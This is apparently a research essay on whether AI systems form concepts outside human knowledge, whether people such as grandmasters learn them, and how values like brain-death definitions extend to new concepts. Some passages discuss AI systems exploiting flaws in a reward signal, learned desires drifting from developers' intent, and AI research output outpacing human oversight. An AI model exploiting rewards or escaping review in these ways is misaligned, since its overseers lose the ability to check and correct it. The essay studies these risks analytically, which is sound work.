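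AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can form concepts without human data, but not that these concepts would fall outside existing values. The rules of Go decide who has won, so even a strange new joseki (a standard sequence of corner moves) raises no doubt about what counts as success.

### AI scientists

Developers have also built "AI scientists" to do research in the natural sciences. These systems usually combine a language model with tools for searching the literature, running code and criticising their own ideas, and a few also control laboratory equipment. Bisht and colleagues argue that these systems are useful collaborators but can't make discoveries on their own. They list some of the best-known achievements, including a candidate drug for an eye disease and millions of candidate crystal structures. In each case, people chose the problem, provided the data and decided what would count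 as success.

Bisht and colleagues tested how original the underlying models are by asking 12 leading models from four developers to produce hypotheses in two areas of natural science. Some tasks involved interpreting evidence and others were open-ended. On both, the models' hypotheses converged on similar meanings. Bisht and colleagues think training on human preferences may be part of the cause, because raters tend to reward answers that fit what they already believe. They cite Kirk and colleagues (2023), who found that such training makes a model's answers less varied.

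The similarity of the models' hypotheses is limited evidence against the view that current models readily produce new concepts when asked for a hypothesis. The models were trained on much the same literature, so they might converge even without preference training. Scientists who had read the same papers might converge too, and similar hypotheses can all be right. Twelve models could also agree on a hypothesis that no human had proposed. A better test would compare the models' hypotheses with those of human experts and then check which ones led to useful research.

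Simulated discovery tasks by Ding and Li (2025), which Bisht and colleagues cite, give a more direct sign of difficulty. Language models could extend known results a little but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis. Shechtman's discovery required noticing such an anomaly. A system that had learned from the crystallography of the time might have treated the fivefold pattern as an error, as many scientists did.

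Bisht and colleagues blame some of this on the published record, because scientists mostly publish successes and rarely write down which procedures fail or which measurements look suspicious. Records of failure can be useful for training models. In an experiment by Raccuglia and colleagues (2016), a model trained on unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions that would work.

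Mathematicians don't publish most of their failures either, but this did not stop Claude, because it could produce its own. A proof checker takes seconds, while an attempt to make a new material can take months, and scientists then have to interpret the result. At two months per failure, a laboratory running one attempt at a time would need more than a century to accumulate the 650 failures that Claude went through in August. Computer simulations take hours, and they only estimate whether a material will be stable. Bisht and colleagues accept that AI systems may already work autonomously in mathematics, and they see the obstacle in fields that depend on physical tests.

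Machines have contributed something new to science in documented cases. Dharna and colleagues mention algorithms that designed quantum optics experiments which researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. Each working design is a new result, but turning one into a general principle takes further work. The two types of multiple sclerosis are closer to a new concept, but people had chosen the data that revealed them.

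AI may reduce the variety of questions that scientists ask. Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics shrank by 4.63% as AI use grew. Bisht and colleagues, who cite this study, think the range shrank because AI works best on questions with plenty of data. The study covers people who use AI tools, so it provides little evidence about what an autonomous system would study, but it does suggest that faster research need not produce more new concepts.

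### Pope's limit and where the gains accumulate

Pope expected that AI systems could improve their data only to a limited extent without new experiments. The record since 2023 supports this in the natural sciences, where the main advances still depend on new measurements by people or laboratories. In mathematics, AI systems went much further than he seems to have expected. They settled problems in many areas without new human proofs, because they could generate arguments and have a computer check them. Pope could answer that these arguments and the results of the checks are new data. That would defend his claim about abilities but weaken his claim about values, since people did not supply this data and have not read most of it.

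These concepts have done no harm to human values so far, because they concern primes, manifolds and positions on a Go board. A new concept would be most likely to divide something people care about in fields such as medicine, where experiments still slow AI systems down. The need for experiments would offer less protection if developers built simulations good enough to replace many of them, as Bisht and colleagues recommend.

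Byrnes's argument also requires a system to accumulate its discoveries. AlphaGo Zero clearly did this, since training stored each improvement in its weights and later improvements built on it. Silver describes the process as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of one another. The language models that now do mathematics accumulate discoveries in a less obvious way. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two other new results from OpenAI's release, so the model used its earlier results in later work. The model need not have learned anything to do this, because it can build on a written theorem without any change to its weights.

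A growing share of mathematics is now in a form that machines can build on. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in September 2026, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math has translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. Any later system can use these theorems, whichever company built it, and so can people.

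People still carry some ideas from one AI system to another. In one of the AI-generated arguments that OpenAI released on 6 October, Alpöge recognised a form of Stepanov's argument without the repeated zeros. He began working along those lines with Anthropic's Claude the same day, and that work led to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis six weeks later.

In the natural sciences, people do most of the work of accumulating knowledge. Many AI scientists keep a memory or a shared notebook during a project, but Bisht and colleagues find that these systems revise their beliefs only in limited cases. If a new battery material conducted electricity less well than predicted, for example, a current system would tend to dismiss the measurement as noise, even though it might be a reason to rethink how charged particles move through the material. Bisht and colleagues want developers to give AI scientists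 a lasting record of their beliefs that they can revise as results come in. A system with such a record would be better able to turn an anomaly into a new concept, and could keep using that concept in later projects even if no scientist had noticed it.

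## Evidence on whether people can learn a machine's concepts well enough to judge them

Go professionals learned AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences by studying its games, although the program could not explain them. People can evidently learn some concepts that a machine found first. But a person's judgement of a concept is worth little if they have not grasped it, so it matters how many machine-found concepts people can learn and how much work each one takes.

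The most careful test comes from chess. Schut and colleagues posted their study of AlphaZero in 2023, and the journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues write H for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge, and they looked for concepts in M but outside H. The two sets overlap a good deal. In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that many human chess concepts could be read off the program's network, though it was trained without human games. The overlap may shrink as a network processes a position. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human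 concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which account for the program's strength.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers at every layer. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this list, meaning a set of weights, v, whose weighted sum is higher when the concept is present. To find such directions they use the way AlphaZero picks a move, which is to search ahead and compare possible continuations. They take the continuation it prefers and a worse one, and solve:

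minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of the worse one. Minimising the sum pushes most of the weights to zero, so the direction depends on only a few features. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the inequality trivially, so a practical version needs a margin. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. The method is meant to find concepts without anyone specifying them beforehand, but it will miss any concept that the network stores in a more complicated form than a direction.

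Many of the directions found this way represent familiar ideas or apply to a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger player scores about 60% of the points. The researchers then applied two filters.

One filter tested whether another AI could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. The search for such a student eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the others. It improved much faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it reached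 a level that had taken self-play 10,000 to 250,000 training steps.

The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt it better no matter how many patterns were allowed, which removed another 27.1%. Of a thousand candidates, fewer than 20 would survive both filters.

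The novelty filter compares games, so a concept that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could pass it. The teachability filter is a more serious limitation because it selects concepts that a closely related program can learn from examples, and these are probably easier for people to learn too. The study can therefore show that people can learn some machine-only concepts, but not what share of them.

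### What four grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four of the surviving concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts to them. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
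|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

(The journal version puts the fourth player's gain at 6 percentage points. That fits 7 of 16, whereas 7 of 15 would be a gain of 9.)

After teaching, the success rate rose from 25% to 47%, so some of the best players in the world still missed more than half of the puzzles. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If improvements and declines were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5.5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, but they call the study only a proof of concept.

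Unlike the AI students, the grandmasters had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues describe no players who spent the same time on ordinary positions, so some of the gain may reflect practice, or easier puzzles in the final round. The players may also have worked out that the answer was usually the odd-looking move. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility, but think it less likely with people who look for non-obvious moves for a living. They also mention overthinking, which I think could have hidden some real learning.

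Habit accounts for many of the misses. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a central square, following principles that every player learns. AlphaZero moves the bishop two squares further, lets a pawn chase it away, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance exposes the black king, though the detour looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Players count a queen as nine points and the other two pieces as six, so they seldom consider such a trade unless it wins at once. Here the trade leaves White better off, but it would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

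In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero's plan included sacrificing a pawn near its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed ideas about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily between sides of the board. People also play to exploit an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time, which AlphaZero never had a reason to do.

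The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, but it is less clear what the player learned. Schut and colleagues say they can't state exactly what the two puzzles have in common for AlphaZero. They mapped the concept's links to concepts that already have names and found connections with gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these only hint at a definition. A player can find the right move more often without having learned the concept, for example by using several half-right rules. That hardly matters in chess, but it would matter if the player had to say where the concept stops applying, because people asked to judge outcomes would need to know which outcomes they were judging.

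### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had no words for the concepts they were learning. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines need new words for the concepts they don't share, as chess players needed "fork" and "pin". A new word also makes people less likely to assume that a machine's concept matches a familiar human one. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it a sentiment neuron. That name makes it easy to assume that the unit follows the human idea of sentiment everywhere.

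A language model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add a word that appears nowhere in the model's training text and write prompts that contain it, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training then adjusts the new embedding, e, and freezes everything else in the model:

minimise over e the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

Here x is a prompt containing the word, y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and the loss L falls as the model comes to favour y⁺. When the word is not in the prompt, the model is exactly the original.

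Two of their demonstrations teach a human concept to a machine. Google's Gemma model never produced answers of the requested length when the range was several hundred words, but it did so much more often when given a new word for keeping to a length. Gemma was also bad at guessing a number from 1 to 9, because it nearly always said 5 or 7. After 100 guesses it would have found a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time, whereas ten random guesses succeed 69% of the time. A new word for variety brought it much closer to random guessing.

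In the demonstration relevant to machine-only concepts, Hewitt and colleagues started from the machine's concept rather than a human one. They had Gemma, a language model, score its own answers, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest and lowest scorers, so that the word stood for whatever Gemma scored highly. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was extremely not good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. People could learn from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly. The difference in its scores was small (3.8 against 3.2 out of 5), partly because Gemma gives almost everything a 4.

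Some researchers expect larger models to come to understand the world as people do, which would close the gap between human and machine concepts without new words. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this seemed plausible while machines were catching up, but a machine that surpasses people has, by definition, learned something they haven't. Others would prefer a complete map of a network's inner workings. The reply to them is that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a tiny worm and still can't explain the worm from the map. Both replies are reasonable, but they show only that a gap exists and that a map won't close it, not that new words will. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and that a new word helps only if the learner can grasp the concept.

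### Asking a model what its new word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to turn these words into something people can read. They trained Gemma on words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, and then asked it what the words meant. Although Gemma had seen examples of each concept but no definitions, it described the word for wrong answers as indicating "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

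A model can make such a description up, so they tested each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and measuring how much of the effect remained:

share of effect = (x − b) / (t − b)

Here x is the score with the description, b is the model's ordinary score, and t is the score of the examples that taught it the word. The words themselves averaged 92%, their descriptions 83%, and the best single-word synonyms 39%. A stronger model had compiled the descriptions from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. Some results were well below average. The description of a word that made Gemma overuse "like" reproduced only 32% of the effect, though the word itself reproduced all of it.

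The test measures whether a description works on a machine, so a description of a machine-only concept could score 100% and still teach a person nothing. When Gemma was asked for synonyms of its word for single-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Requesting "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is about 65% of the full effect. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini, a separate and larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It passes most of the test, but a human reader learns almost nothing from it.

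A model's description of a word it has learned can also be noise rather than evidence of an alien concept. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught a different model, Mistral 7B, a new word for answers that suit children. When asked what the word meant, the model sometimes replied with made-up words such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word, which the model had hardly ever seen in an answer.

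In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose a concept they already had, so they could recognise a bad description. For a concept that nobody has, they would need another check, such as testing whether people who read the description can pick out new cases. The chess study came closer to such a test, although it used no descriptions.

### Learning from a machine's designs

In Mario Krenn's work in quantum optics, people learn over a longer period, studying a machine's solution until they can use the idea themselves. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* recounts how Krenn and other doctoral students in Vienna spent months in 2014 trying to design an experiment that would produce a particular quantum state. Krenn wrote a program, Melvin, that combined standard laboratory components. He left it running overnight, and by morning it had produced a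 design. His supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, noticed that the design was asymmetric although the state they wanted was symmetrical, and thought the students had missed the design because they were biased. The experiment succeeded four years later.

Krenn and his colleagues also drew a general technique, now known as entanglement by path identity, from Melvin's designs. It makes the paths of photons from different crystals overlap, so that nothing reveals which crystal a photon came from. Once physicists understood why this worked, they could use it to design experiments without the program. This is a fuller kind of learning than the grandmasters showed, but it took specialists much longer than the grandmasters spent on their puzzles.

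Melvin's design may have been unusually easy for people to learn. Robert Fickler, who worked on the experiment, told Quanta Magazine that he thought the team could have found the design without Melvin. If so, the concept was only just beyond what people already knew, and such concepts are probably the easiest to learn. The physicists also had theory to help them work out why the design succeeded. A doctor looking at an unexplained grouping of patients may have much less to help them understand it.

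### Proofs that outrun understanding

Mathematicians used to learn from a proof both that a theorem is true and something about why. The AI proofs of 2026 often establish that a theorem is true without helping them understand why. A computer can certify a proof of millions of lines before anyone has read it.

Many mathematicians object that this misses the purpose of their work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, calls for action on the problems that AI causes in mathematical research. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) explains why he helped write the declaration and describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, said much the same in a statement that Leiden University (2026) published.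 In September, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them had only ever been a proxy for understanding.

Others worry about the flood of weaker work. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the Union's publishing committee, sees fantastic possibilities in AI as an honest research assistant, but says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that most of what is happening is "a total mess". STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because authors can now write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, each author may submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains it. The conference still received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in either of the two previous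 years.

The videos are a sensible test, since a person who can't explain a proof probably hasn't understood it. But they test authors one paper at a time, and somebody has to watch each video. They also don't help with a result that no human author can explain.

People are better able to judge outcomes than one might think from the mathematicians' complaints. They can judge the uses of a theorem without following its proof, just as they can judge the uses of quantum physics without understanding the theory.

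### More than anyone can read

If there are too many concepts, people will be unable to judge them all, even if each is easy to learn. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much 10,000 AI agents doing research would write. At about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second each, they would produce roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would read about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, that ratio will reach a million to one within four years.

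The comparison overstates the problem in one way, because nobody needs to read every word. Most of the text would be calculations and dead ends, and a supervisor who had learned a concept could skip much of the text that merely applied it. The number of new concepts is a better measure of the work, though no one knows what that number would be. If one concept worth learning turned up in every billion tokens, the agents would still produce a thousand a day. In the chess study, it took four world-class players to partly learn 13.

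People would have to rely on summaries, and Lermen points out two difficulties. A summary that cuts the text by a factor of ten thousand has to come from a system that people already trust, and building such a system is an unsolved part of alignment. People also tend to stop checking an automated process once its first few outputs turn out well. The summariser would have to choose which machine-only concepts to report, and that choice depends on what the system already treats as important, as Byrnes argued about explanations.

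Developers could require a system to report only the new concepts that changed which option it recommended. This might help, because it would greatly shorten the list. But it would still miss the disease researcher's division if the system had treated that division as unimportant from the start, because the division would then never have changed the recommendation.

### Knowing a concept and knowing its worth

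The grandmasters had one advantage that supervisors of a research system would often lack. The rules of chess determine who wins, so they also determine what a concept is worth:

worth of a concept = E[result with it] − E[result without it]

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and E is the average over many games. A grandmaster who has learned when to give up a queen can find out the idea's value by playing, even if the move still feels unnatural. Krenn's colleagues were in a similar position because they knew which quantum state they wanted before Melvin produced a design.

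Mathematicians have already lost part of this advantage. They disagree about how much a proof is worth when nobody understands it, and more checking won't settle this because they already agree that the checked proofs are correct.

Hewitt and Tafjord also tested a purer example of a machine's concept. Besides words for seven simple concepts, they trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. With the word in the prompt, Gemma produced such answers about 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it had only a few examples to imitate. A person who studied enough of these answers to recognise them just as reliably would have learned a machine's concept, but would still have no reason to want more or fewer such answers. They could check whether the answers were more accurate or more useful, which people already value. If the answers were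 no different in those respects, knowing the concept would not tell the person whether it mattered.

The usual ways of teaching these concepts make it harder for people to judge them independently. The grandmasters learned each concept from the moves that AlphaZero preferred, and a new word gets its meaning from preferred and rejected answers, so the learner picks up the machine's evaluation along with the concept. This does no harm in chess, where the learner can test the evaluation. But a doctor who learned to distinguish two types of a disease by studying which patients a system had treated first would also learn the system's priorities, and might later present them as a human judgement. A developer could avoid this by teaching the doctor from cases in no particular order. The doctor would then have to decide which group to treat first using values formed before anyone knew about the two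 types.

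## Evidence on whether existing values reach concepts that came later

Doctors, lawmakers and scientists have often had to apply values to things that nobody knew about when those values formed. This is usually easy. For example, people already had rules about property, and those rules covered stealing smartphones. It is harder when a discovery separates things that had always gone together, because people then have to work out which of them they cared about. Brain death and laboratory models of embryos are two such cases. Because both are unusually difficult, they illustrate how applying existing values to new things can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

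### Brain death

Until the 20th century, a person's breathing, heart and brain stopped at about the same time, because the failure of one soon caused the others to fail. Nobody had to decide which of these events was death itself. Mechanical ventilators could then keep air moving through the lungs of someone whose brain had stopped working, while the heart, which sets its own rhythm, went on beating. The French doctors Mollaret and Goulon described such patients in 1959.

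It mattered whether these patients were alive, because surgeons may not take a heart from a living person and doctors may stop treating a dead one. Few people doubted these rules, but the rules did not establish how to classify a warm body with a beating heart and a brain that would never work again.

In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors should count patients in irreversible coma as dead. Its reasons were that these patients were a heavy burden on their families and on hospitals that needed the beds, and that an outdated definition of death could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. The committee chose its definition partly for these practical consequences, which suggests that the old rules did not settle the matter by themselves.

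American states then passed different laws, and in 1981 a presidential commission responded with the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law for states to adopt. *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains that under the Act, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or all functions of the brain, including the brain stem. *Brain death debates* reports that more than 40 states have adopted the Act.

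The Act kept the old test and added a new one without explaining what the two have in common. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, argues that the drafters gave up conceptual clarity to make the law widely acceptable. Clinton cites a rival model law from the 1980s, by James Bernat and collaborators, as evidence that a statute could have stated its philosophical commitments more clearly.

This lack of clarity has since caused trouble because some patients who pass every clinical test for brain death still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that controls hormone release. They have not lost all brain function, but the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines allow doctors to declare them dead. The Academy first published its guidelines in 1995 and last updated them in 2023, according to *Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death*.

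The Uniform Law Commission, which is responsible for the Act, considered revising it in 2023. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes the competing proposals. One would have changed the law to match the guidelines. Another, by Omelianchuk and colleagues, would have counted people as dead once they had permanently lost consciousness, the ability to breathe unaided and the reflexes of the brain stem. Some physicians wanted to abandon the concept of brain death, and legal scholars had earlier suggested calling it a legal fiction that draws a clear line. The Commission paused its work without agreeing on a new text.

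Experience from before the ventilator could not have decided between these definitions:

| Patient | Heart and lungs only | The 1981 Act, read literally | Omelianchuk and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and breathing have stopped for good | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| On a ventilator, with no brain function | Alive | Dead | Dead |
| On a ventilator, with only hormone control left in the brain | Alive | Alive | Dead |
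| Permanently unconscious but breathing unaided | Alive | Alive | Alive |

Before ventilators, doctors saw only patients like those in the first and last rows. All three definitions agree about those patients, so the doctors' judgements could not be used to choose between the definitions. The disease researcher's judgements about past patients had the same weakness, because they fitted more than one rule.

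People mostly kept their old values and changed the concept those values referred to. Surgeons still may not take a heart from a living donor, but the law now counts fewer people as living. However, people applied the same values differently. New Jersey lets people with religious objections opt out of the brain test for death, so two patients there in the same condition could differ in whether they are legally dead.

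The process was also slow. The Harvard proposal came nine years after the first description of these patients, and the model law came 13 years after that. In 2021, 40 years after the model law, more than 100 scholars signed a statement that supported revising it but opposed one of the proposed revisions. DeCock and Feikles (2025), in a commentary on a review of brain-death law and ethics by Drabiak and colleagues, still consider the main issue to be whether patients whom doctors declare dead by brain criteria are actually dead.

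### Embryo models

The rules on embryo research had a more precise boundary. Several countries forbid scientists to grow a human embryo outside the body for more than 14 days. *Comparison of the 2021 International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) guidelines* explains that the primitive streak appears at about that time. The streak is a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, and once it has formed, an embryo normally can no longer split into twins. The limit is also easy to enforce, because a laboratory can count the days from fertilisation.

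Scientists have since learned to grow structures that resemble embryos from stem cells, without egg or sperm. These embryo models have no date of fertilisation and can skip stages of development, so counting days does not show how far they have developed. *Complete human day 14 post-implantation embryo models from naive ES cells* describes models that a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported in 2023. The team followed the international guidelines of the time, and its models did not go beyond the stage of a 14-day embryo, though they lacked some of that embryo's features. This applies the old limit by analogy, using resemblance instead of age. But the old rule sets no standard for how close the resemblance must be to matter, because it covered only real embryos.

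The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, has changed them twice in recent years. In 2021 it stopped endorsing the 14-day limit for real embryos. *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public* reports that under the new guidelines, a specialised review body may approve longer experiments if local rules permit them and the public supports them.

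The 2021 guidelines also introduced rules for embryo models, and *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021) explains the reasoning behind them. The ISSCR required specialised review only for "integrated" models, those that include an embryo's supporting tissues and might develop further. *Stem cell-based embryo models* (Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues, 2025) revisited these rules, and later that year the ISSCR dropped the distinction between integrated and other models. Every three-dimensional model now needs a scientific rationale, a defined end point and suitable oversight. Scientists may not transfer a model to a womb or grow one to the point where it might be viable.

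Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, think the new framework is clearer but still has problems. It is uncertain where an embryo model ends and a structure that imitates only one part or stage of an embryo begins. Scientists might also spread the work of building an integrated model over several projects, which could delay the specialised review.

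Some scientists want to raise the limit for real embryos to 28 days. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* reports that in 2021 British researchers examined rare embryos of 16 to 19 days and found that nerve cells had not yet begun to form. This gives people who care about the beginnings of a nervous system a reason to extend the limit, but it is less of a reason for people who care about when an embryo becomes a single individual. Both groups could support the 14-day rule for decades without discovering that they disagreed. Other scholars would keep the 14-day rule until society reaches wider agreement, because the present rule has political legitimacy.

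People have applied an old value to embryo models by forbidding anyone to put one in a womb, and they have revised the 14-day rule for real embryos. They have mostly added procedures, with committees judging cases as they arise. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) replaced its first classification of embryo models after only four years, much faster than the debate about brain death has moved.

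Predicting the effects of each choice would not have settled either case. Doctors largely agreed about what would happen to a patient on a ventilator, but disagreed about whether the patient was still alive. The people who debated these questions could ask themselves what they cared about, and they had years to do it. An AI system that acted within days of a discovery would have to predict the answer people would reach.

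### Why extending a concept looks easy

In the August 2025 essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that people underestimate how hard this is. He returns to the plan of making a learned concept, such as "human flourishing", an AI system's strongest desire. A system that keeps adjusting its desires to fit a reward signal tends to exploit flaws in the signal, and fixing the desire in place would prevent that. But Byrnes thinks of a concept as a loose bundle of associations that changes as the system learns, so the fixed desire could come to favour things the system's developers never intended.

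The problem appears when associations that usually go together no longer do. For example, developers might want a system to be corrigible, which roughly means willing to accept human correction. Byrnes asks how such a system would judge talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which fits some of what people mean by "corrigible" and conflicts with the rest. He expects new technology to produce stranger cases.

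A person in that situation would think about it from several angles, notice their own reactions and eventually form a view. Byrnes does not know what an AI system would do. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the confused concept with new ones that it does not value, and so become indifferent.

Byrnes thinks an illusion hides this problem. Many words partly mean "good" or "bad". For example, a cook who likes salt and hates nutmeg might say that one person seasoned a dish with salt and another contaminated it with nutmeg. "Flourishing" is one of these words. Someone who asks whether a strange future would count as flourishing is mostly asking whether it seems good, and uses all their instincts and moral reasoning to answer. The concept seems to extend well to new situations because people consult their values every time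 they apply it.

In simplified form, the difference is:

a person answers yes if R(s) > 0

an AI system answers yes if M(s) > c

Here, s is a situation, R(s) is how good it seems to the person after reflection, M(s) is how closely it matches the system's learned concept, and c is a threshold. The two rules could give the same result for every situation that people have described and still give different results for the next one. Developers could try to build human-like social instincts into the system, but Byrnes considers that a different plan.

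Byrnes also notes that researchers disagree about how bad the resulting mistakes would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect a gradual decline or a future that is good but much worse than it could have been. He expects the mistakes to be obvious and severe, partly because he thinks many common-sense ideas about what is good rest on confused concepts, but he admits he has no crisp argument for this.

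The debate about brain death suggests a limit to his argument. Everyone involved could consult their own reactions, yet they reached different conclusions, so access to human reactions does not guarantee a single correct way to extend a value. It does ensure that at least one person accepts the answer, a safeguard that an AI system relying on M(s) would lack.

One commenter thought AI systems probably have something comparable to these reactions. Models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions acquired from human writing and from the principles their developers train them on. The commenter also thought that much of the morality relevant to alignment comes from culture rather than instinct. Before the 18th century, almost nobody objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. Utilitarianism, which gives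 equal weight to everyone's welfare, developed through arguments that a language model can also learn from, and some people now feel its conclusions strongly.

Byrnes agreed that today's language models are basically fine, and attributed this mainly to their imitation of human writing. He expects future systems to rely less on imitation and more on reinforcement learning, which would weaken that influence. He also replied that utilitarian compassion draws on an instinct people already had. No movement has formed around whether trees have an even number of leaves, because nobody has an instinct to care. But the exchange led him to say he might have been thinking about the illusion somewhat wrongly.

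The example of slavery supports the commenter's claim that reasoning can change what people feel. It also raises a problem for the hope that AI systems will extend existing values faithfully, since a system that did so in 1700 would have extended the acceptance of slavery too.

### Tests that use familiar concepts

Chatbots often give sensible answers when asked whether an imagined technology would help people flourish. Byrnes does not count this as evidence that models can extend values to new concepts, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Copying a human mind into a computer would be new, for example, but many people have already written about whether they would want it. Byrnes says there are also truly unfamiliar things, as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian. A commenter replied that humans may not extend their values that far either,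 since an Egyptian would be appalled that we don't worship Ra properly.

*token and taboo* shows how hard it is to find a question people have not already discussed. Its author asked five models, ten times each, to name present-day taboos that might deserve questioning, and they often succeeded. But the author could not rule out that the models had memorised some answers, perhaps from a list Steven Pinker published in 2006. One commenter had already seen people openly question every taboo reported.

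Researchers who study moral reasoning face a similar problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses the same work to distinguish acceptable answers from the ability to reach them for the right reasons. A model that only reproduced patterns could do well on familiar dilemmas but have no basis for judging a new concept.

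The most encouraging results come from *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), which used 100 dilemmas for which people had listed the points a good answer should cover. When three leading models wrote ordinary answers, they scored 68% to 72% against these lists. When the models wrote their own lists, they captured 84% to 89% of the human content. On a set of 100 dilemmas, lists by 11 models also contained more than twice as many points missing from the human lists as the human lists contained points missing from the models' lists.

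Zhu and Lazar conclude that earlier tests underrated the models. However, four much smaller models captured 81% to 86% of the human content, almost as much as the leading ones. This suggests that most of the points were common in the text that all the models had trained on. The result is not evidence that a model could recognise a moral consideration that nobody had written about.

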